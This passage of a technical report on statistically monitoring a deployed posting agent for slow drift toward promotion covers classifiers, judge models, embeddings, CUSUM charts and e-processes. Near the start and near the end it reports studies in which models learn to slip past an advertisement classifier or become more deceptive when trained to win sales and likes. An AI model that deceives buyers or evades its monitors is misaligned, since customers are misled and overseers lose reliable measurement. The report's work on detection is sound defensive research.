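The ModernBERT result is encouraging, since the classifier had never seen these styles in training. But switching to newer models reduced the decision trees' hit rate to 72.1%, even with the original instructions. If a provider updates the posting agent's model, an old classifier could therefore detect less promotion because the new model words it differently.

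Using the classifier to correct the agent creates a similar problem. One competition team trained a rewriting model on feedback from its advertisement classifier. The classifier then detected 23% of the advertisements in that model's answers, compared with 66% in other teams' answers. An organisation that rejects every post its classifier flags should use a different method to measure the promotional share.

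A judge model needs only instructions, not training examples, but this approach failed almost completely in the competition. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh gave Llama 3.1 four examples and asked for a one-digit verdict, and it flagged two of the 6,748 answers. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and current models are far more capable, so this result isn't a good guide to what a judge can do now. The instructions may matter as much as the model's capability. General-purpose models consistently did worse when Idahl and colleagues gave them a short summary of their scheme instead of the full rules and examples. A judge for the posting agent should get the whole rule, including borderline cases that the two colleagues have argued over and settled.

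### Correcting for the instrument's errors

An imperfect instrument can still measure a share, provided its error rates are known. If *p* is the true promotional share, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the observed share is

$$o=p\,h+(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose 5% of posts are promotional, the instrument catches 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The observed share is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.3%. Nearly half of the flagged posts are not promotional, because ordinary posts are so much more common.

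Now suppose the false-positive rate rises to 8%. The observed share becomes 0.045 + 0.076 = 12.1%, although the agent is no more promotional than before. A provider's update to the judge model could cause this, as could a harmless change in the agent's style even if the judge model stays the same. When Kiesel and colleagues reviewed their own classifier's mistakes, the false alarms included 26 answers with bold type or headings, 13 that used the verb "consider" and 8 with very positive vocabulary. Such a classifier may flag more of an agent's posts as promotional if the agent starts using headings.

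The operator can turn the formula round to recover the true share:

$$p=\frac{o-f}{h-f}$$

Adjusting the 8.3% reading with the correct rates gives 5% again. If the operator adjusts the later reading of 12.1% with an out-of-date false-positive rate of 4%, the result is 9.4%, and the operator reports that promotion has almost doubled.

Rescoring the stored launch posts will reveal a change in the judge, because the posts are the same as before. It won't reveal errors caused by the agent's new style, which the old posts don't contain. To find those errors, someone has to label a fresh sample of current posts by hand, including posts that the instrument did not flag.

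The hand-labelled sample also has to be large. If the instrument flags 8 of 200 ordinary posts, the estimated false-positive rate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%. With false-positive rates in that range, an observed share of 8.3% could mean a true share from 0.7% to 7.1%, even if the hit rate is known exactly. Automatic labelling therefore makes more sense for an agent that writes thousands of posts a week than for one that writes 100.

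A fall in the hit rate can hide real drift. The precision and recall published by Heineking and colleagues imply that their decision trees had a false-positive rate of about 5.3%. If 5% of posts are openly promotional and the trees catch 91.4% of those, they flag 9.6% of all posts. If the agent then doubles its promotion to 10% of posts but switches to the hidden style, of which the trees catch 43%, they flag 9.1%, and promotion appears to have fallen slightly.

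The formula also shows why the F1 score is a poor guide for choosing a detector to track a rare kind of post. The best competition entry, with an F1 of 0.773, caught 75.8% of advertisements and wrongly flagged about 8.9% of ordinary answers. The runner-up, with an F1 of 0.639, caught 47.3% of advertisements and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If the true share of advertisements in samples of 400 posts rises from 5% to 10%, the share flagged by the winner rises from 12.3% to 15.6%, which is about 2.0 times the standard error at the starting level. The share flagged by the runner-up rises from 2.7% to 5.1%, about 2.9 times its standard error. The runner-up therefore shows the increase more clearly even though it misses more than half of the advertisements, as long as its error rates stay the same.

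### Distance between embeddings

An operator can summarise a month's posts by averaging their embeddings, then measure how far that average has moved since launch. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, used a similar method on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Kopteva converted the title and first 300 characters of each sampled post into a vector of 384 numbers, averaged the vectors across posts, and measured the change from each average to the next as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

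The distance is never zero, even when nothing has changed. Let μ be the long-run average embedding of an unchanged agent's posts, and let σ² be the average squared distance of a single post from μ. The average of *n* independent posts has an expected squared distance of σ²/*n* from μ. Two such samples each contribute that much error, so

$$E\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

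This is the noise floor for embeddings. With an illustrative σ² of 0.7, it is 0.014 for two samples of 100 posts and 0.0035 for two samples of 400. An operator who cut the sample size from 400 to 100 would see the squared distance quadruple even if the agent had not changed. Cosine distance between averages behaves much the same way. Kopteva's rule of checking the sample size before reading any other measure is a good one.

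The promotional share can change a lot without moving the average far. Suppose the average promotional post and the average ordinary post are 0.5 apart. If the share rises from 5% to 15%, the overall average moves by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared distance between one week's average and another's. That distance would be about 0.0165 instead of 0.014, so a tripling of the promotional share would barely show.

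To tell whether 0.0165 is unusual, the operator needs to know how much the floor varies. Kopteva compared the distances between newer and older posts with distances from shuffled samples. The operator can do the same by pooling the launch posts and the current posts, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measuring the distance between the groups. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of distances that chance produces. If posts come in bunches, the operator should shuffle whole days or weeks, because shuffling single posts would make the floor look too low.

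Even a distance well above the floor shows only that the content changed, not how. The posts might have shifted from courses to exam results, or from long explanations to short ones, and either could produce the same distance as a shift towards selling. Kopteva had a similar problem because the Moltbook feed mixed discussion with promotional and mechanically repeated posts, which could not be separated later because the stored record held only averages. The organisation should therefore store the embedding of every post and the version of the embedding model.

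It can then measure movement in a chosen direction. If *a* is the average embedding of the promotional launch posts and *b* that of the others, the operator can calculate

$$\hat\delta=\frac{(\bar x_{\text{now}}-\bar x_{\text{launch}})\cdot(a-b)}{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

This estimates the change in the promotional share if only the proportions of the two kinds of post change, which is a strong assumption. It ignores movement at right angles to the chosen direction. The sample record contains only 20 promotional posts, and if most of them advertise courses, neutral news about courses will also count as movement towards promotion.

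Anchor texts, which are short examples of wanted (positive) or unwanted (negative) behaviour, are another way to give the measurement a direction. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) scores a text by its average cosine similarity to the three closest positive anchors, minus its average similarity to the three closest negative ones. The software scores the prompts that users send to a coding agent, not the agent's output, although it is described as a drift detector for agents.

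Wang tested it on 100 hand-written prompts, half matching good practice and half matching known mistakes. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen good prompt above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Anchors written as maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", scored 0.51. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised the score to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. Simple keyword matching scored 0.62.

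The final version reached 0.92, but only after Wang added ten anchors based on prompts that the software got wrong in that same test. Wang acknowledges that this number doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. The abstract gives 0.83 for separate prompts from real sessions, but later in the paper Wang writes that the results of that test are still to come. The 0.92 is best read as evidence that the wording of anchors matters a great deal.

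The posting agent's anchors should read like posts. "Places on the autumn course are going fast, so book today" would be a better negative anchor than "avoid being too promotional", which is unlike any post the agent would write. The anchors and their weights should also stay fixed. Wang's software multiplies an anchor's weight by 0.7 after each false alarm and by 1.1 after each correct one. This may improve the alerts, but it changes the measuring scale, so the operator would have to rescore the launch posts with the new weights before comparing them with recent posts.

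## Statistical methods for detecting slow change

Labelling every post gives the organisation one number a week, the share of its 100 posts that were promotional. It then has to decide when those numbers show a change. An alarm that is too sensitive sends people looking for problems that don't exist, while one that is not sensitive enough lets drift continue for months. Most of the methods factories use to manage this trade-off also work for AI agents, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold. The calculations here assume the labels are correct, so they leave out any classifier error.

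### A year of drift against two references

Suppose the promotional share starts at 5% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point a week, reaching 18% after a year. If a week's 100 posts are independent, that week's share has a standard error of about 2.2 points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 100). For simplicity, we first ignore random variation and follow the expected share.

Comparing each week with a rolling reference, the average of the previous four weeks, almost never detects the change, even though the share more than triples over the year. The reference lags the current week by two and a half weeks, so it is always about 0.6 points lower. The difference between one week and the average of four others has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the gap is a quarter of a standard error. With an alarm at three standard errors, the normal approximation gives a 0.3% chance of an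 alarm in any one week, compared with 0.13% if nothing were changing.

The gap between the expected share and a fixed reference of 5% grows every week. In week 27, the expected share passes the limit of 11.5%, which is three standard errors above the reference.

Random variation usually triggers this alarm earlier, because one unusually high week is enough. About half the agents drifting in this way would have had a week with 12 or more promotional posts by week 14. An unchanged agent with a 5% share would also have such a week, and so cause a false alarm, about once every 230 weeks.

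### Cumulative sums

A limit on single weeks ignores the weeks before. Shares of 8%, 9% and 8% in a row are each unremarkable for an agent with a 5% baseline, but together they are suspicious. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-p_0-k),\qquad S_0=0$$

Here *x* is the week's share, *p*₀ is the fixed reference and *k* is an allowance, the weekly excess that the chart ignores. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of weeks with low shares can't offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In the lecture notes *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, Maghsoodloo (2013) gives detecting gradual shifts as the chart's main use.

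With *p*₀ = 5, *k* = 2.5 and a threshold of 10.9 points (five standard errors), the total stays at zero through week 10 because the excess is never more than 2.5 points. Week 11 adds 0.25, week 12 adds 0.5, and so on. The total reaches 9.0 in week 18 and 11.25 in week 19, when the alarm goes off.

| Week | Expected share | Gap to previous four weeks | Gap to fixed 5% | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
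| 5 | 6.25% | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 8.75% | 0.6 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 19 | 9.75% | 0.6 | 4.75 | 11.25 (alarm) |
| 27 | 11.75% | 0.6 | 6.75 (alarm) | 38.25 |
| 52 | 18% | 0.6 | 13 | 225.75 |

CUSUM also works on much shorter timescales. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it to monitor how surprising an agent's behaviour is on each of several channels and catch a failure before the task ends.

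### False alarms and delay

Statisticians describe a chart by its average run length, the average time until it raises an alarm. This should be long while the agent is unchanged and short after a real change. The software company SAS publishes tables of run lengths for normally distributed data, with the allowance and threshold in standard errors. The table below lists run lengths from SAS and the week in which the example drift would trigger each chart. SAS has no entry for the last row, so that run length comes from a formula.

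| Allowance (points) | Threshold (points) | Average weeks between false alarms | Alarm on the expected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 118 | Week 12 |
| 1.1 | 8.7 | 335 | Week 13 |
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 931 | Week 14 |
| 2.2 | 5.4 | 716 | Week 15 |
| 2.2 | 6.5 | 1,963 | Week 16 |
| 2.5 | 10.9 | About 530,000 | Week 19 |

The formula is Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses to design charts:

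$$\text{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta=\delta-k,\quad b=h+1.166$$

*δ* is the true shift and *h* is the threshold. *δ*, *h* and *k* are all in standard errors. For an unchanged agent, *δ* is 0.

With an allowance of 1.1 points, each step up in the threshold nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only one week. This trade is worthwhile until false alarms are rare enough. With an allowance of 2.5 points, the chart goes 10,000 years between false alarms, far longer than necessary for an agent that publishes 100 posts a week. The usual rule is to set the allowance at half the smallest lasting shift worth catching quickly. An allowance of 1.1 points therefore suits a rise from 5% to about 7.2%. According to SAS, the chart takes an average of ten weeks to detect a sudden jump of that size.

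However, weekly counts are not quite normally distributed. At a share of 5%, they have a longer tail on the high side, so false alarms come sooner than the tables indicate. For the chart in the third row, a rough calculation with binomial counts gives about 500 weeks to a false alarm instead of 931. That is still about twice the 230 weeks for the limit on single weeks. With random variation included, this chart would detect the drift by week 14 in more than half of cases.

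### Errors in the baseline

These figures all treat 5% as the agent's true launch share, but the organisation has only an estimate of it. The standard error of that estimate is about 1 percentage point for a baseline of 500 posts and 1.1 points for the 400 posts in the sample record. The 1.1-point error is half the standard error of a single week's estimate.

A CUSUM adds this error to its total every week. Suppose the true share is 5% but the launch posts gave 3.9%. The chart then records an excess of 1.1 points a week even though the agent has not changed. With an allowance of 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9, the average time to a false alarm falls from 931 weeks to 38, according to the SAS table. If the launch posts gave 6.1% instead, false alarms would almost disappear, but the chart would detect the drift in week 18 instead of week 14. An error of at least 1.1 points in either direction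 happens about one time in three.

A longer baseline makes a control chart's false-alarm rate more predictable, but the improvement is slow. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM chart that should have given a false alarm every 100 observations on average. Even with a baseline of 1,000 past observations, far more than four weekly counts, the actual average still differed substantially from one baseline to the next.

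Gandy and Kvaløy raise the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. The operator draws many artificial baselines from the launch data, calculates how much each would change the false-alarm rate, and picks a threshold that keeps the rate acceptable for, say, 90% of them. They found that this added only a modest delay to detection. Another option is to drop the fixed starting value. When the launch rate is uncertain and the size of the change is unknown, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) favours a change-point model, which compares the data before and after each possible date of change.

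### When an agent is supposed to change

A fixed reference also flags changes that the organisation wants. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered 50 questions from memory and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so a good agent had to change its answers too. A chart with limits set from an early period repeatedly raised alarms over this learning, while one with limits set from the latest 200 steps raised few.

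Helm and colleagues prove, for independent data, that a rolling reference can detect a lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. From then on, the chance of an alarm is the same as if there had been no shift. Using a CUSUM doesn't solve this, because the rolling reference causes the problem. In the posting example, the weekly gap of 0.6 points is smaller than any allowance in the table above, so on the expected path a CUSUM with a rolling reference would stay at zero all year.

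They conjecture that no monitor can both accept every legitimate change and catch every harmful one. The conflict is less severe for the posting agent than for their simulated agents, because people know which changes they intended and can replace the reference to match them.

### Why repeated checking breaks ordinary tests

An operator might skip control charts and test each week whether the share differs from 5%. A standard test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if someone runs it once, on a sample whose size they chose beforehand. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

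Testing all the posts since launch each week, instead of only the latest 100, slows the problem but doesn't remove it. The accumulated result wanders at random, and given enough time it will cross any fixed significance limit. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from psychology, a study on the benefits of "power posing". Its lead author later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had tested about 25 people, looked at the result, and then added 10, 7 and 5 more, checking the result after each addition.

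CUSUM is designed for repeated checking, so it avoids this mistake. But its published run lengths are averages that depend on the assumed distribution. They do not limit the chance that an unchanged agent will ever trigger an alarm.

### Evidence as winnings

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that people can check as often as they like. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each post, at odds that are fair if the share of promotional posts is still 5%. One possible bet doubles the money if the post is promotional and multiplies it by 0.947 if it isn't. At a 5% share, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the gambler has no advantage if the agent hasn't changed.

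The two multipliers are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability of the outcome if the share were 10%, divided by its probability at 5% (0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95). After *n* posts, the money is the product of all the multipliers:

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

£1 becomes £0.19 after a week with 5 promotional posts, or £7.89 after a week with 10. A second week with 10 raises the £7.89 to £62.

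A large sum is evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, because a bettor is unlikely to win much at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, if the odds are fair, the chance that a starting sum of £1 ever grows to £1/*α* is at most *α*. An operator who raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, whether they check once a year or after every post.

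*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to stop an agent partway through a task it is likely to fail. The method has to estimate the two probabilities from past runs, so it sets the threshold from data instead of relying on Ville's inequality.

The simple version of the game reacts slowly to a change that comes late. In the posting example, the early weeks look more like 5% than 10%, so by week 8 the gambler's £1 has shrunk to about a tenth of a penny. It recovers and passes £20 in week 19. If the agent had first run unchanged for a year, the £1 would have shrunk so much that it would have taken a long time to recover.

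Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo solve this in *E-detectors* (2022) by starting new games as monitoring goes on. With a fresh £1 each week, the total across all the games is

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})\,L_t$$

where *L* is the week's combined multiplier. An operator who raises an alarm when the total reaches £500 will wait at least 500 weeks, on average, for a false one. On the expected path, the drift in the example triggers this alarm in week 16. That is two weeks later than the CUSUM with a similar false-alarm rate, but the guarantee doesn't need a normal approximation.

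The guarantee is also weaker, because it now covers the average time until a false alarm rather than the probability of ever having one. A detector with restarts can keep the stronger guarantee, but its detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

Betting doesn't remove the problem of an uncertain baseline either. If the true launch share was 6.1% and the operator bets against 5%, the bets favour the operator from the start, even without drift. The operator could instead bet against 7.6%, the upper end of the interval in the sample record. This keeps false alarms under control for any launch share up to 7.6%, but it delays detection, because the share in the example doesn't pass that level until week 11.

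### Telling a changed agent from a changed judge

If a judge model labels the posts, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed. Rescoring old posts can reveal this, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the idea into a continuous test. Before monitoring starts, people score a set of texts, called anchors, and those scores stay fixed. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the scores the judge gives them has to come from the judge.

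Li's test is an e-process on the gap between the judge's score *y* and the human score *h*, both from 0 to 1:

$$g_i=\frac{y_i-h_i+1}{2},\qquad e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)$$

*q*₀ is the average of *g* at launch, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier scores. The wealth is the product of the *e* values. This bet gains if the judge becomes harsher, and a mirror-image bet gains if it becomes more lenient. Suppose *q*₀ is 0.5, *λ* is 1, and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.1 lower. Each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.05. Li's alarm threshold for five scoring criteria was 100, which the wealth would reach after 95 anchors. If the judge rescored one anchor for every five posts, the posting agent's operator would wait almost five weeks for the alarm.

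Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries, all with human scores. Li ran each condition 60 times on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change coming after item 300. The main setup used 200 anchors and rescored one of them after every five items. One real change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Another gave the original judge a stricter prompt.

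Li compared the e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was a z-test at the 5% level, which compared a window of recent gaps with the launch value after every new score. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed. In each cell, the first figure is for answers and the second is for summaries.

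| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the new model | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test compared a rolling window of recent data with a fixed value from launch, so its false alarms came from repeated testing and not from a moving reference. In 16 of the 60 runs with answers, it raised an alarm before the change. Li calls this test the industry default, but it is easy to outperform because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. The Page–Hinkley result is more informative because that test had a false-alarm rate similar to that of the e-process and still missed most of the switches to the more lenient model.

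With answers, the e-process took a median of 498 items to detect the new model, the equivalent of five weeks of posts. All the changes in the experiment were sudden, so the results don't show how the methods would rank on a judge that drifts slowly.

Li also ran a separate monitor on the system's own output and used a rule to decide whether the judge or the system had changed. The rule attributed the change to the judge if the anchor alarm came before the main alarm or within a set number of items after it. With that number set to 300, the rule correctly attributed the change to the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs with answers and in all 120 with summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the system. By design, the rule left that decline for people to investigate after they had dealt with the judge.

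The rule became unreliable when there were too few anchors. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 items. The main monitor reacted long before the anchors did, and in 48 of the 60 runs in which the rule gave an answer, it attributed the change in scores to the system, which had not changed. An organisation that made this mistake might rewrite its agent's instructions when the actual cause was an update to the judge.

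### Betting on what will change in a text

The promotional share detects only the kind of drift that someone chose to count, so it misses praise without an invitation to book. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to detect as texts arrive.

Before each new text, the monitor guesses from the earlier ones what may have changed. It might ask, for instance, "Does the post praise a course?" It then compares the answer for the new text with the average answer for a stored calibration set from before monitoring began:

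$$r_t=\hat f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat f_t(Z_i),\qquad M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

Here *f* is the current guess, *X* is the new text, and the *Z*s are the *m* stored texts in the calibration set. The total grows on average only when the guess is right. The monitor can change its guess for each new text and still control false alarms, because it fixes the guess before seeing that text. The calibration set stays the same as the guess changes, which gives the method a fixed reference.

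The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. In simulations, 30 texts, the number used in all the main experiments, were enough for nearly every setting, but 10 were too few when the target was 10,000 observations between false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues first used restaurant reviews in which the proportion mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Apart from a monitor that was given the true difference between the two sets of reviews, the fastest monitor used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions. It soon found the right question and was only slightly slower than the monitor given the answer. A fixed monitor was slow even though it used an embedding of the researchers' written description of the coming change. A plausible description of promotion may therefore be a poor way to detect it. The wording of anchor texts similarly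 mattered in Wang's tests.

In one test on bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The monitor that detected the change fastest in both tests combined the language model's questions with a second monitor that looked for changes in embeddings.

The third test, which came closest to a deployed agent, used doctors' corrections to clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The corrections came from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model in February 2026. The combined monitor and the embedding monitor detected the change fastest this time, probably because the update had changed the notes as a whole. The language model's questions detected it more slowly but were more useful for finding out what had changed. In one stream, the share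 of edits that removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%, which matched doctors' reports that the drafts had become more concise.

The language-model monitor is affordable for an agent with 100 posts a week, with a median cost of $2.26 for a stream of reviews and $13.59 for one of clinical notes. But every stream, including those of clinical notes, switched abruptly from texts before the change to texts after it. Slow drift would be harder for the monitor to detect, because it learns by dividing past texts into "before" and "after", and a steady rise has no clear dividing line.

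### Assumptions that deployed agents violate

Most of these calculations assume that posts are independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this assumption rarely holds in deployment. Users respond to earlier answers, retrieved sources change and tools create feedback loops, so each output depends on what came before.

Even simple dependence between posts can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the posting agent follows every post with a second one of the same kind, such as a reminder after each course announcement. The 100 posts then contain only 50 independent decisions, and the standard error of a weekly share rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points. If the operator keeps the allowance of 1.1 and the threshold of 10.9, Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm about every 94 weeks instead of every 931.

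E-processes can work without full independence, provided the chance of a promotional post, given everything that came before, is at most 5%. The reminders violate this condition too, because a promotional post is certain to follow each announcement. In Li's test the condition holds by design because the software draws the anchors at random. For live posts, the operator can treat each announcement and its reminder as one item, or set the limits from the observed spread of weekly counts, which takes many more than four weeks of data.

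The methods also assume that the mix of inputs stays the same from week to week. If the news feed carries more course announcements, the CUSUM total rises even if the agent responds to each item as before. A second chart that tracks the answers to the probe set should not rise in that case.

Finally, the baseline period has to be free of drift. Zhou and colleagues require that all calibration texts come from before the change and that the model answering the monitor's questions does not itself drift. An organisation that starts counting after drift has begun can't meet the first condition. If it began in week 20 of the example, it would record about 10% as normal. Three standard errors above that is 19%, and the share would reach only 18% by the end of the year.

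## Controlled experiments on what makes agents drift

An alarm on the share of promotional posts shows that an agent has changed but not why. To isolate causes, researchers have rewarded models for winning over an audience, pressed agents to abandon an assigned goal, and filled models' context with arguments and reading material. None of these experiments counted promotional posts over months of use, though the closest one trained models to sell.

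### Training models to win customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source.

The audience was another language model, gpt-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

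El and Zou trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to produce the winner. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what all 20 characters had thought, since those thoughts can show which part of a pitch worked. For each product description *a*, the two methods minimise

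$$L_{\text{RFT}}=-\log\pi(m_{\text{win}}\mid a),\qquad L_{\text{TFB}}=L_{\text{RFT}}-\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two versions, and the *t*s are the characters' thoughts.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. The simulated audience compared each trained model's texts with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. A judge model, gpt-4o, checked the texts for deception. For sales, it judged whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, using wording based on US consumer law. For the other two tasks, the table shows the share of texts with numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source.

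| Task | Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
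| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

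Deception rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it praised soft, flexible silicone.

Nobody rewarded claims for being false, but the audience chose between pitches without checking them against the product description, so an attractive made-up claim could win a sale without penalty. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise some of these claims.

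The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate came with a 5.7% relative rise in misrepresentation, and the 14.0% rise came with a gain of 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also come from two models. Qwen's sales results fit a trade-off even less well, because its misrepresentation rose by about half while its win rate hardly moved.

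### How far the sales result reaches

The relative increases sound large because deception was rare to begin with. Llama's 14.0% rise means about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the increase in Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers, from 17 to 49.

El and Zou repeated the experiment, replacing the characters with profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again in all four sales comparisons. Invented numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average this time, and in social media posts they fell in three of the four comparisons. The increase in misleading sales pitches therefore seems small but consistent, while the other effects depend more on the audience.

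These rates are low enough that errors by the judge model could matter. If gpt-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, these errors would account for nearly half of Llama's original rate of 2.28%. El and Zou compared the sales judge with human labels on 20 pitches and found agreement on 18, but that sample is far too small to measure a 1% error rate.

They also tested whether the gain in persuasion carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and spent no money.

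A control group of models trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped isolate the audience's effect. Without one, some of the change could come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches won.

Other training experiments support the general finding but suggest that the size of the effect varies. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over goods such as rice. When they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. This is useful independent evidence because the task and the training method were both different. However, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The deception rate moved two percentage points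 one way when the reward favoured the business and two points the other way when it favoured honesty.

One company's study of its own product suggests that training a model to sell need not make it much less honest. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, plus 34,000 examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product claims. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 live websites to browse with or without the agent. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the agent, while unsupported claims, returns and complaints stayed within limits set beforehand. A filter also checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so the training examples may not fully explain the result. Tannenbaum froze the model before the trial, so the trial can't show how the model would change with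 further training on sales.

The main gap for the posting agent is that these experiments measured honesty, not the share of posts that were promotional. El and Zou's sales models wrote only promotional texts from the start. Their social media task is closer to the posting agent's job, but nobody counted how many of the posts tried to sell something.

### Competing goals in a trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied drift that occurs while an agent works, without any training that changes the model's weights. Their agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers divided the available stocks into a profitable, polluting group and a cleaner, less profitable group, so the agent could not serve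 both goals.

Each agent first completed a neutral run with an empty portfolio, no competing messages and only its instructions in the context. This served as the baseline. Let φ be the fraction of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal. The drift score is

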